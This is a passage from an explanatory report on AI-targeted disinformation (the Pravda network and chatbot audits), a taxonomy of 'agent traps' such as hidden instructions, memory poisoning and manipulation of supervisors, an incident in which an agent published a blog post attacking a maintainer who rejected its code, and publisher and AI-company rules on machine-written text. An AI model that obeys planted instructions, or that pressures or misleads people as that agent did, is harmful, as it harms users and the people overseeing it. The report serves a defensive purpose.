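Political publishers have worked on a much larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, a student project at the University of Michigan, describes the sites as near-identical collectors and redistributors of news aligned with the Russian state. An agent should therefore count a hundred of their pages making the same claim as one source at most.

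The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was probably trying to reach AI systems more than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). People now call this tactic "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the intention almost certain and reports that the network has used AI tools to publish in bulk. Much of the evidence for that intention is indirect, drawn from the volume and repetitiveness of the articles.

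The network's pages could reach an agent through its model's training data or through its own searches. DFRLab found some of the pages in Common Crawl, which many developers use for training data, but that doesn't show that any model learned the network's claims. Developers can filter such pages out, as TildeOpen's developers did. An agent can't undo its training, but it can decide how much weight to give a page it finds in a search.

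### Why audits of chatbots disagree

The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

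Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating each prompt in several sessions in Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Fourteen of those 34 came from prompts that NewsGuard had used, and the other 20 came from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories about biological laboratories. The researchers found little sign of successful grooming and concluded that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages.

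They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The breakdown above separates the two, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted the answers. Their own study used only 13 prompts, so the 5% is less precise than 416 answers would suggest.

The data-void explanation is compatible with deliberate manipulation. A network that publishes on subjects nobody else covers will fill data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void on purpose. Their evidence is about why a chatbot cites a page and doesn't show why someone published it.

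Later audits support the view that results depend heavily on the questions. The largest, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The think tank Demos tested claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

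*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers, including answers that warned the user. Claude presented the claims as true in 28% of the answers that repeated them, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

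| Audit | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, mostly very specific | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |
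| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |

The audits also used different models and definitions, so the table can't show a trend. The models have probably improved at some of this. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked false claims from China, Iran and Russia and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

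For most people's questions, the low figures are probably the better guide. But research agents may run into data voids more often, because they break a broad question into many narrow searches. For example, a user might ask how the war in Ukraine is going, and the agent might search for who controls a particular village.

GDI asked AI models about Volnoye, a village that Russian sources falsely said Russia had captured. It asked Mistral eight times, and the answers ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

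That missing confirmation is evidence against the capture. Suppose that independent monitors would report a real capture 80% of the time and a false one 2% of the time. Their silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, which lowers a 50% belief to 17%. If the defence ministry would have announced the capture whether or not it happened, its statement doesn't raise that belief, however many sites repeat it. Silence is much weaker evidence when nobody was likely to write about the subject, as with a small company's new product.

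Blocking known propaganda sites removes them from search results but may not improve the answers, because it doesn't supply the reliable page that was missing. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The answers agreed with the claims about as often in both cases (10 and 13 of 34), although the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

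### Six kinds of agent trap

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, groups web content that targets agents into six categories. Content in each category attacks a different part of the system, from what an agent perceives to the person who supervises it. The last column of the table applies the earlier distinction between beliefs and commands.

| Category | How it works | Beliefs or commands |
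|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Hides instructions where people won't see them, such as in a page's code or an image's data | Commands |
| Semantic manipulation | Uses slanted or authoritative wording to skew the agent's reasoning | Mostly beliefs |
| Cognitive state | Puts false material in the agent's memory or in the documents it searches | Mostly beliefs |
| Behavioural control | Tells the agent to break its rules, leak data or start other agents | Commands |
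| Systemic | Exploits the way many agents react to one signal or to one another | Either |
| Human-in-the-loop | Uses the agent to mislead or wear down the person supervising it | The supervisor's beliefs |

Two categories, semantic manipulation and cognitive state traps, are mixed. Semantic manipulation includes harmful instructions disguised as a security exercise to get past a checking model. Cognitive state traps include false examples and rewards that teach an agent to behave differently.

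The Fudan posts and the Pravda articles best fit the cognitive state category, which covers fabricated statements published where agents will retrieve them. Semantic manipulation covers softer methods, such as calling a product "the industry-standard solution". Plenty of ordinary advertising uses the same methods, so an agent that recognizes semantic manipulation on a page still doesn't know whether the page's claims are false.

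An agent can also pick up a false belief when no one is trying to deceive it. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which people give a model a nickname online, the model picks up the nickname from a search or its training data, and it then behaves in a way that fits the nickname. For example, a chatbot that people often called "RoboStalin" might give its surname as Stalin. Franklin and colleagues say something like this arguably happened to the chatbot Grok in July 2025.

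The evidence is stronger for some categories than for others. One study cited by Franklin and colleagues found that instructions hidden in page code changed a model's summaries in 15% to 29% of cases. In later planted-page tests by Chen and colleagues, models almost never followed hidden instructions but often accepted false evidence, so traps that target beliefs may now be harder to resist. Franklin and colleagues call the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories more theoretical. Franklin was less cautious on social media, writing that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory demonstration doesn't show that anyone has used the method on the web.

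### Agents as publishers

In the Fudan test, a model drafted the articles, but people chose the subjects, edited the text and decided to publish it. The vendor's customer chose what to promote. Nobody could have carefully reviewed 215,128 buying guides, so some of those pages may count as agent-authored, but a person still decided to build the sites. In all these cases, people used AI to influence what agents find.

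An incident from February 2026 comes closer to an agent acting by itself. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. The agent's operator later said, anonymously, that they had not reviewed the post before it appeared. If so, the agent chose the target and the words, but a person had given it a blog, left it to work unsupervised and told it to hold strong opinions and not back down. Outsiders have only the operator's account of how the post came about.

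The post was an attempt to pressure a person, not to mislead other agents, but it could still mislead an agent that finds it while researching the maintainer. Such an agent should treat the post as one side's account of a dispute and read the original exchange about the code, which is public.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Threads there in which agents appear to persuade one another are weak evidence that any of them decided to. People are supposed only to watch, but they set up the agents and can tell them what to post. Security researchers also soon found that people could post there while posing as agents.

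Laboratory studies show that agents can influence one another when researchers arrange it. Franklin and colleagues cite simulated attacks in which fake agents pushed a group towards a wrong answer, because the other agents treated them as independent voices. In another, a harmful image placed in one agent's memory spread to almost all the others. *Agents of Chaos* studied agents with their own email accounts and lasting memory in a live laboratory, but it was a red-teaming exercise, in which people look for ways to make a system fail.

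None of these cases shows an agent deciding for itself to publish false pages in order to mislead other agents. It may still have happened, since readers can rarely tell from a web page what instructions its author had. To tell whether the agent or its operator made the decision, an investigator would need the operator's instructions and a log of the agent's actions up to publication.

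## The rules that publishers, search engines and AI companies have set

Rules on machine-written text differ mainly in whether they judge a page by how it was produced or by how good it is. English Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, restrict text because a model wrote it. Google judges pages by their quality, whether a person or a model wrote them. OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models not to obey instructions found in web pages. Anthropic also asks them to be sceptical of unreliable sites, which is different from being sceptical of machine-written text.

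### Bans on machine-written text

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned using language models to write or rewrite articles. The previous guideline had covered only new articles generated from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). One supporter of the ban, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, said that reports about model-written text were overwhelming editors.

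Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest changes to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules, so an article can contain machine-translated text without breaking the ban. The first exception soon narrowed from "refinements", in the version Adair quoted on 23 March, to "basic copyedits", in the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) four days later. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives examples such as correcting spelling or splitting an overlong sentence, and treats any substantial rephrasing as rewriting.

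Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) bans AI-generated answers, including answers that users wrote themselves and had a model reword. The site introduced its ban in 2022. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* summarises the reasons, which are that users expect answers from people, models can't reliably cite sources, and anyone who wants an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere. Stack Overflow adds that a model-written answer may misrepresent where its knowledge came from, even if the user credits the model. The company behind the site has since tried out an AI "Answer Assistant" to reduce unanswered questions, so it evidently thinks machine-written answers are useful in some settings.

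An agent doesn't need its answers to come from people. If a machine-written answer contains code, the lack of reliable sources matters less, because the agent can often run the code to see whether it works. But the agent's own model could probably have written a similar answer, so the page may add little.

### The cost of checking fluent text

Wikipedia's editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether they wrote coherently and showed knowledge of the subject. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross says that AI models make those signals unreliable. Ross is chief technology officer of the non-profit, which runs Wikipedia assignments for students. Promoters also used to work hard to imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone, but now they can use a model to do it. Ross adds that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles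 a target.

Editors therefore have to check what the text claims, which takes much longer than reading it. Suppose a model writes an article with 30 cited claims in a minute, and an editor needs five minutes to compare each claim with its source. Checking the article would take two and a half hours. Wikipedia puts that work on whoever wants to keep the text. According to the information page, editors who are nearly certain that a model wrote a passage may act on that alone, without finding a specific error. Anyone who adds or restores the passage has to show that it meets the rules.

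This is a sensible way to protect volunteers' time, but the case for excluding the page outright is weaker for an agent. An encyclopedia is responsible for all 30 claims, while an agent researching road deaths may need only one, which it can check in a single step.

The checks Wikipedia's editors make are still useful to agents because they show where machine-written pages tend to go wrong. Ross says current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match specific claims to specific sources. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes a Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* with a model-written passage that cited real but off-topic German and French works. The French work was about a different species. An agent that counts origins by following footnotes therefore has to open each cited work and check that the claim is there.

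Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the Wiki Education panel that every student passage a detector had flagged failed Wikipedia's citation standard in some way. This is one teacher's experience, and Wunsch was looking for faults in the flagged work. Without the same scrutiny of unflagged work, we can't tell how much worse the machine-written passages were.

### False accusations and the evidence editors need

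Wikipedia requires more evidence to punish a person than to doubt a text. Its guideline doesn't allow sanctions based on writing style alone, because some people write like AI models. The *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, an advice page, says a detector's result should never be the only evidence for accusing someone.

The same guide cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell about 90% of the time whether a model had written an article. It concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. This is right only if about half the pages the expert examines are machine-written. If one in ten is machine-written, and the expert is right 90% of the time about both human and machine-written pages, examining 100 pages would produce nine correct tags and nine false ones.

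Wikipedia's quickest form of deletion requires signs of AI writing that are hard to explain any other way. 林 lists leftover chatbot replies, odd technical markup, and citations that don't exist or make no sense. Editors must first rule out typing errors and dead links, and a high score from an AI detector doesn't count. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that editors need a way to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can generate them. But the information page says these criteria seldom apply.

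Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also lets editors undo a series of someone's contributions without reviewing each one. The contributor must have been inactive, be blocked for AI use, or have admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, unless other editors reach a consensus that removal is appropriate. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that a model very likely wrote. Anyone may restore the text after checking all of it against its sources.

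An agent could treat publishers in a similar way. After finding several invented citations on one site, it could stop relying on the site's other pages until it had checked the claims it needed. It can also act on weaker evidence than a Wikipedia editor can, because giving a page less weight in its notes punishes nobody. But if the agent tells readers that a named journalist used AI, it is making an accusation and should meet the editor's stricter standard.

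Wikipedia is one of the few sites that publish the edit history of each page, so an agent can also use it to check when a suspicious sentence was added. The presumptive-removal guideline says that edits made before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are very unlikely to be machine-written. The date of an edit is much better evidence than a date printed on an ordinary web page, because Wikipedia's software records it and the author can't choose it.

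Readers can't see some other evidence that text came from an AI. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has by default warned contributors who paste in a long enough passage from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The contributor can remove the passage, or keep it and give a reason. 林 explains that the editor recognises these passages from information that comes with the pasted text. It misses any passage that arrives without that information.

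There are few figures on compliance. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that 178 of 3,078 new articles, or about 6%, were flagged as AI. The organisation also ran years of earlier student work through Pangram, which flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch, so few of the 178 are likely to be false alarms. Wiki Education trains its contributors, however, so the rate elsewhere on Wikipedia could be quite different.

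### Machine-written pages as sources

Wikipedia's guidance on sources is more relevant to agents than its ban on writing with models, because it covers which outside pages to rely on. The information page says that editors shouldn't cite model-written works unless a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight published them and editors can verify that the outlet checked their accuracy. The clean-up guide is stricter. It calls machine-generated sources unreliable and lists no exceptions, though it sends questions about sites that mix human and machine text to a noticeboard. Neither page is formal policy.

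Under the information page's version, an editor would reject the insurer's summary of road deaths and cite the ministry's table, losing nothing because the table is available. The exception for outlets with real oversight resembles the one in European labelling law. It depends on whether anyone checked the page, which is a more useful test but hard to apply from the page alone. A publisher can name an editor in the byline, but an agent would need some record of corrections or past accuracy to know whether that editor checks the pages.

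### Google's rules on quality

Google (2023) advises publishers to produce original, high-quality material for people, however they produce it. In its guidance on generative AI, Google says that models can be especially useful for researching a topic and giving structure to original material, but that using them to generate many pages that add no value for users may break its spam policy on scaled content abuse.

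Google also employs people to rate search results, and their instructions follow the same principle. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* quotes a passage saying that using AI tools doesn't by itself determine a page's rating, since people can use them to make both good and bad pages. O'Toole quotes another, under which raters should give the lowest rating when they strongly suspect scaled content abuse "after looking at several pages on the website", even if they can't tell whether a model wrote the pages.

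This approach avoids the hardest part of enforcing a ban, which is proving who or what wrote a page. It also catches worthless pages that people wrote. But applying it requires looking at the whole site. An agent that opened only one of the 215,128 buying guides that Trellner Research counted could mistake it for an ordinary review.

Originality and effort are also imperfect guides to accuracy. The insurer's summary copies a public table and adds little, so a rater might mark it down even though every figure is right. The speed-camera campaigner's post is original and took effort, but it gets the trend wrong. Google tells publishers to focus on accuracy, but an agent still has to check the figures against the table.

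Google makes an exception for shops. Sellers who use AI to write product titles and descriptions for its Merchant Center must submit them separately and label them as AI-generated. Models strongly preferred machine-written product descriptions in earlier tests, so the label could help a shopping agent correct for that preference, but only if the agent receives it.

An agent can't tell from a page's rank how Google's raters would score it, because their scores help Google evaluate its ranking systems and don't directly affect where a page ranks. Graphite found that AI-generated articles make up a much smaller share of Google Search results than of new articles. The rules may explain some of that difference, but it could also arise because older articles and established sites rank better.

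The table shows how much of each rule an agent could apply itself.

| Rule | What the page can show | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's speedy deletion | Chatbot replies, odd markup, suspicious citations | A search to rule out typing errors and dead links |
| Wikipedia's presumptive removal | Almost nothing | The contributor's record and the dates of the edits |
| Wikipedia's limits on machine-written sources | A named publisher or editor | Evidence that the publisher checks accuracy |
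| Stack Overflow's ban | Style, which is weak evidence | Other answers by the same user, or an admission |
| Google's rule on scaled content abuse | Whether this page adds anything | Several pages from the site, and other sites to compare |

### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its "chain of command" determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, summarises the order as platform, developer, user and then guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default. Web pages count as untrusted data, but only the instructions in them are ignored, so an agent can still use a page's figures.

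Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not follow them just because they are in the email. The same applies to what Claude's subagents report back.

An agent can apply this rule to a single page because it only needs to know that the text came from a web page and not from its user. Models seem to follow the rule fairly well, since they almost never obeyed hidden instructions in the planted-page tests by Chen and colleagues.

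OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with a plausible story. A page that gives an agent a convincing reason to act is harder to deal with than one that orders it to, because the agent has to judge whether the reason is true. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that software check every action against what the user authorised and that a person approve payments and deletions, though these controls don't correct a false figure in the agent's report.

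The companies' guidance on weighing claims is more general. The Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to give competing views attention in proportion to their support and evidence. A claim copied to a hundred sites can look well supported, so an agent following that advice has to work out how many origins the claim has. The constitution asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence, and says that it might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. Anthropic also added guidance on source quality to its research agents' prompts, which is a more practical way to steer an agent towards original sources.

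None of this guidance makes machine authorship alone a reason to discount a page. Anthropic's advice on websites is closer to Google's approach than to Wikipedia's, since an agent following it could accept a carefully checked machine-written page and reject a careless human-written one. An agent may still have a stricter rule, because companies and developers also write instructions for individual products and don't always publish them.
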